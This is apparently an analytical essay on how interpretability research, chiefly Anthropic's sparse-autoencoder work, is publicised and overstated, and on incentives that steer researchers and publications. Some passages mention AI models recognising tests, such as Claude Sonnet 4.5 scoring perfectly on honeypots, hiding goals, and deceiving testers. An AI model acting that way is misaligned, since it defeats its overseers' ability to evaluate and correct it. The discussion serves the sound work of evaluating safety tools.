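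The post's clearest overstatement is about faithfulness. Because amplifying a feature changes what Claude writes, Anthropic concludes that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. The steering results show that the features can affect behaviour. But the researchers often had to push a feature to five or ten times its natural maximum, and a direction that alters the output at that strength may do something different, or very little, in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues' later abstract makes clear that they had no rigorous way to check this.

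Anthropic also uses the post to advertise Claude, writing that it is proud of the model's "best-in-industry safety profile". The experiment had no bearing on that claim, but a reader could easily think the research contributed to Claude's safety.

To its credit, Anthropic kept the main caveats. Near the end, it explains that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts, and that finding them all with current techniques would take far more computing power than training the model did. It adds that "we need to show" that the safety-relevant features can improve safety. This restates the paper's most important caveat more hopefully, by presenting a lack of evidence as the next task. An invitation to apply for jobs on the team and a link to a policy memo follow, so Anthropic evidently expected job-seekers and officials among its readers.

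### Golden Gate Claude

Most people remember Anthropic's May 2024 interpretability results for Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified. Anthropic let the public talk to it for 24 hours. When asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas ordinary Claude answers that it has none.

The demonstration confirmed that the feature influences what Claude writes, which the paper had already shown with other examples. It did not establish that steering with SAE features is a good way to control a model. A sentence in the prompt can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge, and when Wu and colleagues later compared the two methods on smaller open models, prompting easily beat SAE steering.

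Golden Gate Claude was one of the more honest parts of Anthropic's publicity for its interpretability research, because anyone could try it and it was clearly not a safety tool. Researchers had found only a small fraction of Claude's concepts, and adjusting one often damaged other behavior, but the demo gave the impression that they could find and adjust any concept.

### Staff posts and the press

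Employees then spread the news on social media. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's sharper critics, described the pattern in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), published the day the paper appeared. He wrote that staff always announce groundbreaking progress, say the model was even more interpretable than they had thought, and end by saying that work remains. He was paraphrasing and deliberately did not link to individuals, so this is weak evidence about what any one person wrote. Among commenters less hostile to the work, Ryan Greenblatt thought excited Twitter users systematically overrated it, and Aaron Scher found the mass upvoting annoying because the paper had no benchmarks and almost no comparison with other methods.

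The New York Times published an article alongside the paper. Casper suspected that Anthropic had orchestrated this, but granted that the article included useful criticism. Scientific journals also brief reporters in advance, so the timing alone is not evidence of wrongdoing, but journals send a paper to outside reviewers first and Anthropic does not. Chris Olah, who leads the interpretability work at Anthropic, told the newspaper that many other challenges lay ahead but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". By the scariest thing, he probably meant whether the method would scale. His caveat about other challenges was real, and a reader would learn from it that the problem remained unsolved, but not that nobody had yet shown any feature to be useful for safety.

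Other outlets kept different parts of the message:

- Axios, in *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), put the "first ever detailed look" in quotation marks and attributed it to the company. It reported that Anthropic had mapped "portions" of the model's mind, and that such models might some day be easier to understand and control.
- VentureBeat, in *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, stated in its own voice that researchers had glimpsed the inner workings of an AI mind for the first time. It also passed on Anthropic's caution that this was very early research and limited in scope.
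- A legal blog post, *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2024), turned the result into a step forward for auditing, with the concession that much work remained before anyone could map a large model fully.

The legal blog went furthest beyond the research. Templeton and colleagues had not audited anything, and they had no miss rate to give an auditor. The blog's readers, presumably lawyers and their clients, have good reason to care about auditing. Its writer also suggested that the research might lead to "direct, feature-level regulation" and to new arguments by plaintiffs about what care an AI developer owes. Exaggeration can therefore also hurt the company, because judges and legislators who believe that a developer can see deception inside its model may hold it responsible for not looking.

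### The claim that the black box was solved

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, made a much stronger claim than any journalist. It told the US government that advocates of AI safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm said this ensured the integrity of open-source models, which is an assurance-level claim about a whole class of models.

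The American version appeared in a letter to President Biden objecting to the executive order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. McNamara (2023), who says he signed the letter, wrote about it in *Open Source AI* on 3 November, so the letter dates from those few days. The firm cited no paper. Of Anthropic's two SAE papers, it could only have meant the October 2023 one, because the study of Claude 3 Sonnet came out more than six months later. If that was the source, the firm within weeks presented a result about a one-layer toy model as proof that nobody need worry about opaque models.

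The firm also made the statement to the UK Parliament, but the date of that submission is less certain. UK Parliament's page for the House of Lords inquiry, *Large language models*, lists a deadline of 5 September 2023 for evidence. A submission that met this deadline would have predated even the October paper, so Anthropic's SAE publicity could not have inspired it. But *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by If Anyone Builds It, places the British statement after the American one, so the firm may have submitted it late.

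If Anyone Builds It is the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival. That gives them a reason to stress how little anyone understands AI, but their account of the aftermath is specific. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and conceded under questioning that it was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has written to either government to correct the record.

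In his May 2024 post, Casper partly blamed Anthropic, arguing that the way the company presents its work "seems to have led to" the statement. Cody Rushing replied in the comments that this was unfair. He agreed that Anthropic may overstate how much its work does for safety, but pointed out that it had consistently described interpretability as far from solved. Nanda concluded that the investors had told "bald faced lies to major governments" and that Anthropic's hype had not misled them. Casper called these points basically fair, but he still wanted to know where such misconceptions come from, and suggested that sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute.

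Anthropic published that sentence in May 2024, too late to have contributed to the letter. The remaining evidence against the company is that its October 2023 publicity came out shortly before the letter, which is weak evidence. Andreessen Horowitz was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI and had good reason to dismiss the black-box objection whether or not a paper supported doing so. Nanda also argues that the letter's claim was outside "the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation", and the October paper supports him, since even a careless reader would have noticed how small the model was. His defence of Anthropic is more persuasive because he works for a competitor, though he also has an interest in protecting the field's reputation.

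Casper's broader complaint is better than his example. Greenblatt put it more carefully, saying that others have systematically overrated this team's work and that the team could do something about it. One commenter proposed that researchers write with hostile readers in mind. The commenter admitted that this has drawbacks, but they would have been minor in this case. Anthropic could have moved one sentence, its statement that it had not shown any use for safety, from the body of the May paper to the list of key results.

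### Amodei's essay

In April 2025 Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which combines a scientific overview with a forecast, a recruitment drive, a challenge to competitors and policy proposals. Some of these serve Anthropic better than others.

The company's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei himself bets that it will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The goal and the forecast are compatible if the 2027 tools only have to work on the models of 2027, or if the goal is a stretch target. But quoting the goal without the forecast makes Amodei sound more confident than he is.

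The forecast is also in tension with his expectation that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He finds it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work, yet his own company is trying to build them and, on these dates, might succeed years before the tools are ready. He openly acknowledges this problem and describes it as a race.

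One of Amodei's remedies is export controls on chips to China. He argues that if the US and its allies had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to get interpretability right before going further. On the essay's dates this may not be enough, because even a two-year delay would only move powerful AI from 2027 to 2029, and interpretability might not be ready until 2030 or later. The gap could be smaller or disappear, since 2027 is the earliest plausible date for powerful AI, while the dates for interpretability are the latest likely ones. Interpretability also gives Amodei an extra argument for a policy that he had supported for other reasons long before the essay, and that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

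His position on regulation also suits Anthropic. He opposes requiring companies to scan their models, at least for now, because the practice is too undeveloped for a law to specify what they should do. He would accept a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability before release. Anthropic already publishes much of this, so the duty would require little extra work from it and might embarrass rivals who do less. His argument against mandates is still a good one, because a law requiring such scans in 2025 would have required something that did not exist.

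Other passages serve as recruitment. Amodei tells researchers that this is an ideal time to join the field, appeals especially to neuroscientists, and mentions open positions at Anthropic. He also discloses that the company is investing in interpretability startups, which gives it a further interest in the field's prospects. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do more, and warns that Anthropic will otherwise try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. A company that cared only about this advantage would be unlikely to urge its competitors to catch up, but by saying this he also tells customers that Anthropic is ahead.

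Several statements in the essay go against the company's interests. Besides conceding the gap between theory and practical value, Amodei admits that researchers have found only a small fraction of a model's concepts and that AI is advancing faster than interpretability. A company seldom makes such admissions when they are false, so they deserve more weight than its good news. But the admissions also help the company, because the essay asks for new recruits and money and so has to present the work as both unfinished and promising.

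The essay is least careful in its summaries. Near the end, Amodei writes that a year earlier nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network, and that "today we can". But earlier he explains that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits (groups of features that carry out the steps of a computation) and had found them by hand. He expects a model to contain millions. When he describes the hidden-objective game, he correctly reports that several teams found the planted problem and that some made productive use of interpretability, but he leaves out that the winning teams also had the training data.

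### The 2027 goal in late 2026

Anthropic has not shown that it is close to its goal of detecting most model problems. Its audits since the April 2025 essay are a real advance on what was available then. But to claim that its tools detect most problems, a developer would have to know roughly how many problems there are and what share of them the tools find. The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 do not report that share, and a company can calculate it only for faults it has planted.

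The company's current wording is also more modest than the goal. Anthropic now says its interpretability team has moved from mapping the insides of models to applying its methods to real ones, with techniques that make it "easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning". The evidence supports "easier", which is a much weaker claim than "reliably". On the same page, Anthropic promotes a method for "turning Claude's thoughts into text", a phrase that leaves out the doubt about how much of such text comes from the activations.

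If the goal means the end of 2027, Anthropic has about fifteen months left to meet it. Missing it would not make the essay dishonest, because Amodei presented the date as a goal and his prediction runs to 2035. The more likely danger is that the company announces success on a looser reading, in which the tools detect most of the problems that researchers thought to plant.

### What Anthropic sells, and what its competitors say

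Anthropic would gain commercially from reliable interpretability. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they cannot use opaque models for these decisions. A company that could explain its model's decisions would face little competition for those customers. In *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers, Anthropic lists finer control of outputs, greater safety, and readiness for regulation as prospective benefits. On regulation, the company writes that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model produced a particular output.

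The sheet's tone differs noticeably from the essay's. Legislators read that the practice is too immature to require, while customers in regulated industries read that it may help them satisfy regulators. The two messages are compatible, since the sheet also describes the research as early and acknowledges that much work remains before the methods are practically viable. But a bank that remembers only the audit trail would be relying on a forecast of what the methods may eventually do. The suggestion that they might improve on prompt engineering also now looks weaker, at least for SAE steering.

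As of late 2026, Anthropic uses interpretability in pre-release testing of the models it sells, so doubts about the tools have become, to some extent, doubts about the evidence for releasing those models. In 2024 an exaggerated SAE result could mislead a journalist or an official, but an exaggerated audit result could now mislead the Anthropic employees who decide on a release. This gives the company a strong reason of its own to get the claim right.

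Anthropic's main competitors present interpretability with less fanfare. Google DeepMind's team published its own disappointing results with SAEs and has set itself more modest aims. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who did pioneering work on SAEs, said in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The If Anyone Builds It site quotes this remark and reports that the heads of all three companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, have acknowledged how little the field understands about current models. The companies broadly agree about the present state of the field, but Anthropic makes larger promises about its future and has attached a date to them.

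Part of the difference may be commercial. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders made interpretability central to Anthropic's direction from the start, and the company has told customers, recruits and governments that this sets it apart. Google has not committed itself to any one method to the same degree, so its researchers can report, with little harm to the company, that a simple probe beat an SAE. But the comparison is rough. Gao was giving his own opinion, and Google DeepMind changed direction because its experiments came out badly. Anthropic's researchers may also be more optimistic for a legitimate reason, having seen the tools work on larger models that outsiders cannot examine.

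## Why managers and new researchers choose interpretability over other safety work

Managers decide which AI safety teams to fund, and new researchers decide which to join. Both decisions depend partly on legibility, which is how easily other people can recognise work as real progress. A researcher who trains an SAE on a small open model can have labelled features and a steering demo to show within weeks. Spending those weeks on what it would mean for a very capable system to share human goals may produce only a better idea of why the question is hard, which a manager can't easily distinguish from no progress.

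### How a field can tilt without anyone exaggerating

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a field has equal numbers of interpretability researchers and theorists, and that their work is equally useful. After a year, 60% of the interpretability researchers have a result that an employer recognises, compared with 20% of the theorists. Employers hire only people who have such a result, and everyone they hire trains the same number of newcomers in their own speciality. If $p$ is interpretability's share of the field, its share in the next round is

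$$p' = \frac{0.6\,p}{0.6\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

The share of researchers working on interpretability rises from 50% to 75% in one round and to 90% in two, although by assumption interpretability is no more useful than theory. This happens without anyone in the example lying or exaggerating. If a student then asks ten experienced researchers what matters most, about nine of them will probably work on interpretability, and people tend to think well of the work they chose.

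Interpretability also gets endorsements from people outside the speciality who have never tried to build the tools. A LessWrong commenter quoted a description of a common pattern in AI safety proposals, in which the writer sets out an overcomplicated scheme, remarks that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, and goes back to the scheme.

The invented example is unfair to interpretability in one respect, because it assumes that a recognisable result gives an employer no evidence of usefulness. Quick feedback also helps researchers find their mistakes. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticised nearly every entry in Nanda's list of ways the field might reduce risk. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that people in the field reason backwards too much from the outcome they want and look too little for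 investigations that give useful feedback. He added that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument would justify almost any research, and that one must examine an agenda's particular difficulties.

Ngo is right about feedback in general, but researchers need feedback on the right thing. An SAE researcher quickly learns whether the loss went down and whether a feature has a sensible label. Templeton and colleagues conceded that nobody had a good way to check whether such measures track what researchers care about. Google DeepMind is using proxy tasks to try to keep the feedback quick and tie it to safety.

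### What newcomers chose in 2023

Charbel-Raphaël backed his complaint with figures on what newcomers were doing. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a programme that teaches engineering skills to aspiring safety researchers, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons, short events at which people attempt a research project, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. Interpretability was also among the most competitive subjects at MATS, and Charbel-Raphaël worried that rejected applicants there were losing their motivation. He admitted that he had been drawn to the field too, and that he had steered too many other people towards it. He had wondered how to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions".

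The person who had run the latest round of ARENA objected strongly in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, saying that the final projects were meant to give participants practice in engineering and group work, and that the organisers had not originally planned to push for safety-specific topics. By this account, many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it. Over the programme, some participants' opinions of interpretability improved and others' worsened, while their opinions of technical safety research as a whole mostly improved.

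This rules out the worst reading of the ARENA count, that 14 groups were committing their careers to interpretability. But the organiser's explanation also fairly describes selection by legibility, since students took up what the researchers around them were doing. The organiser then joined Nanda's group at MATS. The hackathon figure is similarly limited because attendance measures only what people would like to try for a few days.

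Ngo defended the field but thought that, based on these numbers, junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. Another reply attributed the crowding to a lack of alternatives that looked as promising. Charbel-Raphaël pointed to the alternatives he had listed, such as designing AI systems to reason in plain English that people can monitor, and was told, reasonably, that he had listed them without arguing for them. He later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs, but stood by his view of the field's priorities. The comparisons in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods weaken that reason for optimism.

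All these counts predate Anthropic's two SAE papers, and Google DeepMind's team has since changed direction, so they don't describe newcomers in 2026. A good modern count would track applications, places and finished projects in each area of safety research over several years.

### The rocket analogy

The most cynical explanation is that companies like interpretability because it helps them build stronger models. The LessWrong user plex proposed this in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. This surprised plex until a friend remarked that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Likewise, people who can see inside a model may notice where it is inefficient and improve it. Plex wondered how much of researchers' enthusiasm depends on believing their work is purely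 about safety.

This history turned out to be less certain. A commenter pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to modify existing military rockets rather than the military modifying NASA's. Others replied that satellites were militarily important too. Another commenter thought the main purpose was to impress neutral countries with the American system. If so, the space race is a better example of legibility than of hidden military use, because a Moon landing is an achievement almost anyone can recognise.

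The evidence about AI was also weak. Plex cited the Hyena paper, which used interpretability benchmarks to evaluate designs for a substitute for attention that needs less computation in language models. The first person to reply in the thread argued that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened without it, and that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique works. In a separate discussion, a defender of interpretability noted that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from people trying to do more computation in parallel. This person compared using interpretability to improve models to running a country's economy by befriending random citizens, which would teach you something but help less than studying interest rates.

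A more plausible version of plex's claim is that the benefit is diffuse. Anthropic's Chris Olah has shaped how many people think about neural networks, and a commenter compared his influence to that of a good textbook. But companies under commercial pressure tend to neglect benefits spread too widely for anyone to attribute. The same commenter replied that a well-led company might invest in them anyway, but then it's hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

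Safety research also faces other commercial pressures. According to a second-hand remark on LessWrong, Leo Gao has said that his employer, OpenAI, strongly favours safety work that also increases capabilities. That preference would not obviously favour interpretability. Company leaders find interpretability much more appealing than what one participant in the thread called "weird philosophy", but much less appealing than training models on human feedback, which has directly improved products. Another participant accepted that a lot of safety work at AI companies exists for commercial reasons. However, this participant guessed, without giving a justification, that direct commercial benefits explain the funding for less than half of the staff whose stated aim is to prevent AI from taking over.

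### Good projects and good careers

Plex's critics mostly preferred a simpler explanation, that interpretability offers clearly scoped projects with quick answers, while many problems that might matter more for very advanced AI are, in one commenter's words, "utterly soul grinding" to work on. Another commenter had spoken to a fair number of people joining the field and found that interpretability was easier to understand than the alternatives and seemed less strange to academics. Plex replied that this could easily be the main cause. In a later review of the post, plex still held that interpretability could greatly increase capabilities, but accepted that commenters had found other reasons for its popularity.

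Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that interpretability prepares people better than other safety research for ordinary, extremely well-paid jobs in machine-learning engineering, so a young researcher who is unsure about safety work can try it at little risk. He also thought that companies like to sponsor junior positions in interpretability because they know how to evaluate the work and expect some of the people they hire to move on to capabilities work.

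A sceptic in the thread found it plausible that people enter interpretability to learn skills they can use elsewhere. The sceptic doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind supports Nanda's mentoring in order to recruit capabilities staff, but thought this motive could play a part in junior hiring at Anthropic. Someone else suggested that Habryka had cause and effect reversed, and that people who already enjoy engineering choose interpretability because it suits them. Charbel-Raphaël's account of his own choice fits this explanation well.

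The explanations overlap, since a clear project also teaches skills and gives a manager something to judge. They still lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main reason | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for capabilities | Companies expand interpretability teams after the work improves a product, and shrink them when it doesn't | Team sizes over time; internal budget documents |
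| Clear projects, quick feedback | Newcomers also crowd into other safety work with clear projects, such as building benchmarks | Applications and projects in each area |
| Transferable skills | Many trainees later take ordinary engineering jobs, and interest falls when those jobs pay less | Job histories of people who finished training programmes |
| Ease of evaluation | Managers prefer a candidate with interpretability papers to an equally able theorist | Hiring records, or a trial with invented applications |
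| Lack of alternatives | Researchers move when somebody makes a good case for other work | Changes of topic after a new research agenda appears |

Outsiders could check the expectations about newcomers most easily, because job histories are often public and training programmes keep records of applications. Checking the expectations about managers would mostly require private company documents. Even good records may not show the cause. A member of ARENA's staff has said that, in an unpublished analysis, attending the programme made a difference to applicants on the margin of acceptance, but that this might be because attendance is a signal to employers.

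Some of the older evidence suggests that clear projects don't fully explain interpretability's appeal. At Apart Research's hackathons, interpretability drew about three times as many participants on average as other topics, even though one of those topics, safety benchmarks, also gives people a definite task and a quick result. Charbel-Raphaël made a similar point about adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. In 2023 researchers found attacks that worked on leading models without studying the models' internals. He suspected that the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found them. Research on attacks also offers clear projects and transferable skills, so if he is right, something else must make interpretability attractive.

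### Chris Olah and the charge of genius worship

Prestige is one possible reason. When Nanda announced in December 2025 that his team was moving to pragmatic interpretability, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked him for saying so openly. Hendrycks then urged the safety community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", naming Olah, whom he described as a close friend of the inner circle. He wrote that the earlier approach had dominated for years and that its outcome was entirely foreseeable.

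Hendrycks promotes other kinds of safety research, so he benefits if people think less of interpretability. But he deliberately left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, before the results came in, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as hindsight. The omission supports his doubts about the research more than his theory of why others did not share them.

Enough readers disagreed that Hendrycks added a note saying he was surprised and asking which parts they objected to. One person who replied thought the criticism was valid but applied to society in general, and added that admiring heroes helps motivate people. Another defended the community's belief that a few people have far more impact than the rest, but granted that the community overvalues curiosity-driven work compared with simple methods that do the job. Neither gave evidence about why people had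 gone into interpretability.

Olah's influence may have mattered. He co-founded Distill, an online journal known for its beautiful explanations of neural networks, and a commenter in the rocket thread credited it with much of the field's early boost. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that it had fascinated many people entering machine learning. But readers may have admired Distill because its articles were unusually clear, in which case its prestige came from legibility.

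Nanda's announcement can help separate deference from judgement because the poor results for SAEs had already been public for months. If newcomers dropped SAE projects soon after those results, they were probably responding to the evidence, whereas a sudden drop after the announcement would suggest that they were following Nanda. The comparison should exclude applicants to his own group, who have good reason to propose what he wants.

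### Easy to recognise, hard to check

Many people don't find interpretability legible, so legibility is a poor explanation for why others choose it. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that everyone in the field is used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He was writing for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, had organised. So the field is popular among people entering AI safety, but not with everyone in AI.

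Outsiders also have trouble judging claims about mechanistic interpretability, which a LessWrong commenter observed is not very interpretable to a lay reader. Anyone can read about a behavioural test in which a model had the chance to delete incriminating files, see what it did, and decide whether the test was fair, but judging a post about a model's features requires learning a good deal of technical detail first. The commenter worried that partial insights would create a false sense of security, even if every researcher had good intentions, because people can convince themselves that they understand a system better than they do.

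Progress in interpretability is much easier to recognise than to check. Anybody who talked to Golden Gate Claude could see that researchers had found something inside the model, but hardly any of them could have checked whether the feature's label was right or whether finding it made Claude safer. A machine-learning manager can read the code and ask for a baseline, but may have no better evidence about the safety benefit than anyone else. Researchers can therefore win praise for results that few people can check, which leaves a lot of room for inflated claims.

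More sophisticated methods may widen this gap. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* discusses natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put a model's activations into words, and argues that people should trust more complex methods less unless somebody has validated them. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is complex, but people trust it because scientists have validated it. But for the most important questions about a model, such as whether it is hiding a goal, researchers have no known answers to compare with. The post praises the technical write-up of NLAs for recommending the method as a source of hypotheses instead of as proof.

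A defender of interpretability replied to the worry about lay readers that behavioural tests are even less useful against a model that tries to deceive its testers, particularly if it no longer reasons in words. The defender added that researchers could catch false insights by trying the methods on smaller models trained to have known faults. Both points are fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on its honeypots was simple to read but easy to misinterpret, and researchers had to study the model's internals to show how much the score depended on recognising the test. But success at finding planted faults in a small model is only partial evidence that the methods work on a large one.

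### Legible problems

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, applies the idea of legibility to safety problems instead of to research. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while the problem looks unsolved. They may deploy a system with illegible problems because they don't notice the problems or don't grasp their importance. Dai argues that solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He concludes that work on very legible problems could do harm, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

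Interpretability projects are legible, but some of the problems they might reveal are not. An audit that reassures leaders about the one danger they were worried about may speed up a release, as Wei Dai fears, while an audit that shows them a danger they had overlooked does what he recommends. The Sonnet 4.5 audit did some of the latter by turning a suspicion about test awareness into a measured effect.

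Wei Dai's argument assumes that leaders hold back deployment when they can see an unsolved problem. A commenter doubted this and expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with its test awareness disclosed but, by one account, not fully resolved, which is a much milder example. If the commenter is right, solving legible problems does less harm than Wei Dai thinks, because leaving them unsolved wasn't stopping deployment anyway. But making obscure problems legible also does less good.

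Wei Dai himself raises another objection, and credits the general idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People may have to solve legible problems first, learning to align present models before they can align much stronger ones. Interpretability researchers could say the same about reading the internals of today's models. Wei Dai responds by asking whether aligning those stronger models is the most neglected problem, or whether even less legible problems deserve the effort more.

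Work inside companies probably leans towards legible problems, whatever individual researchers prefer, because somebody has to approve it. Wei Dai points out that problems leaders find obscure are also more likely to seem obscure to researchers and funders. Interpretability also fits a company's existing plans. Charbel-Raphaël's main complaint about the field was that it reinforces the idea that people must build dangerously powerful AI and then align it. Amodei opens his essay on interpretability by comparing AI progress to a bus: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." A manager who agrees can fund an interpretability team without first deciding whether the company should build its next model, a question that some less popular safety research would force them to face.

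## What academic publishing rewards and discourages

University researchers rarely have a model to sell, but they need publications to finish a doctorate, win a grant or get a permanent post. The people who judge them usually see the finished paper and not the failed experiments behind it. This gives academics their own reasons to overstate what interpretability can do. When failed experiments go unreported, the literature as a whole can also overstate it, even if every statement in each paper is true.

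### How a useless method gets published

Suppose a team invents a method for detecting deception that is really no better than the baseline. On any one task it has a 10% chance of appearing to win, because the test examples happen to suit it. The team tries it on eight tasks. If luck on one task has nothing to do with luck on the others, the chance of at least one win is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

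The team can now write a paper about the task it won, and every number in the paper will be correct. If twenty teams do this with twenty useless methods, about eleven will have a success to report, so readers will see eleven promising methods and no failures. If each of those eleven teams repeated its winning test on fresh examples, about one would win again. But repeating the test takes time and may leave the team without a paper, so few teams have much reason to do it.

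Real tasks are often similar, so a method tends to succeed or fail on several at once, which lowers the 57%. Researchers can also vary the layer, the SAE size and the prompt wording, which raises it. The team could solve the problem by reporting all eight results or by setting a stricter standard for each task. If a useless method had only a 1.25% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of the eight would be back to just under 10%. Kantamneni and colleagues protected their SAE comparison by choosing each method before looking at the test results.

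Researchers can select examples as well as tasks. The largest SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features. If only one in 100,000 had a clear meaning, that would still be 120 features, more than enough to fill a paper with striking examples. The true share is almost certainly far higher, but readers can't estimate it from hand-picked examples. A random sample of 100 features would give them a fair idea of it, but would make a less striking figure.

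Academics also get little credit for confirming what others have found. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, collects public complaints from language-processing researchers about papers by newcomers to interpretability. The critics called some of the work "not new" and accused the newcomers of reinventing probes. They were often right to complain about missing citations. But a group that independently arrives at an old finding has also replicated it, and none of the researchers quoted gave the newcomers credit for that.

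A sentence about safety is easy to add and can make interpretability work look more important. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) says in its first paragraph that interpretability could help identify misalignment risks, although its experiments measure the quality of SAEs, not safety. The sentence is properly hedged and the paper is critical of SAEs, so the opening reflects the field's convention rather than hype. But a reader who skims many such openings may conclude that researchers have established a link between interpretability and safety that few of the papers tested.

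### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found parts of the salmon's brain that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers can check for it by applying a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and seeing whether the method still produces an explanation.

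Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. They trained SAEs on both kinds and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model read text on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature.

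In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. They worked hardly better than chance in a control where the same word entered the network as different random noise each time. This suggests that the descriptions work for random networks because those networks still turn the same word into a similar pattern whenever it occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about bridges, and a description of that feature will be accurate and get a high score.

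Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each SAE feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, features stayed close to single words. The usual score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they state that they are not claiming SAEs fail on trained models.

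They also cite results that point the other way. Anthropic's researchers had run the same kind of check in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the scores distinguished their trained one-layer model from a random one. Random networks also scored relatively low in the small Pythia models, though the gap between trained and random narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. So the check was known in 2023 and the method passed it, but only on a model far smaller than the ones that matter for safety.

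Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach and left the model alone while they handicapped the SAE. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They mixed 3,200 invented features into activations with only 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and scored each true feature $f_i$ by its closest match among the directions $d_j$ that the SAE had learned:

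$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. A developer looking for signs of a hidden goal would presumably need to find a rare feature. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, and almost all of them when they were equally common. The paper's abstract gives the figure for the other three designs but not for TopK, so critics of SAEs can also leave the more favourable number until later in a paper.

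On real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one version they fixed the directions of the features at random, and in another they fixed what activates each feature. In a third they let the directions move, but only within a certain distance of a random starting point. The partly random SAEs came close on every standard measure:

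| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to what the model knows | 0.72 | 0.73 |

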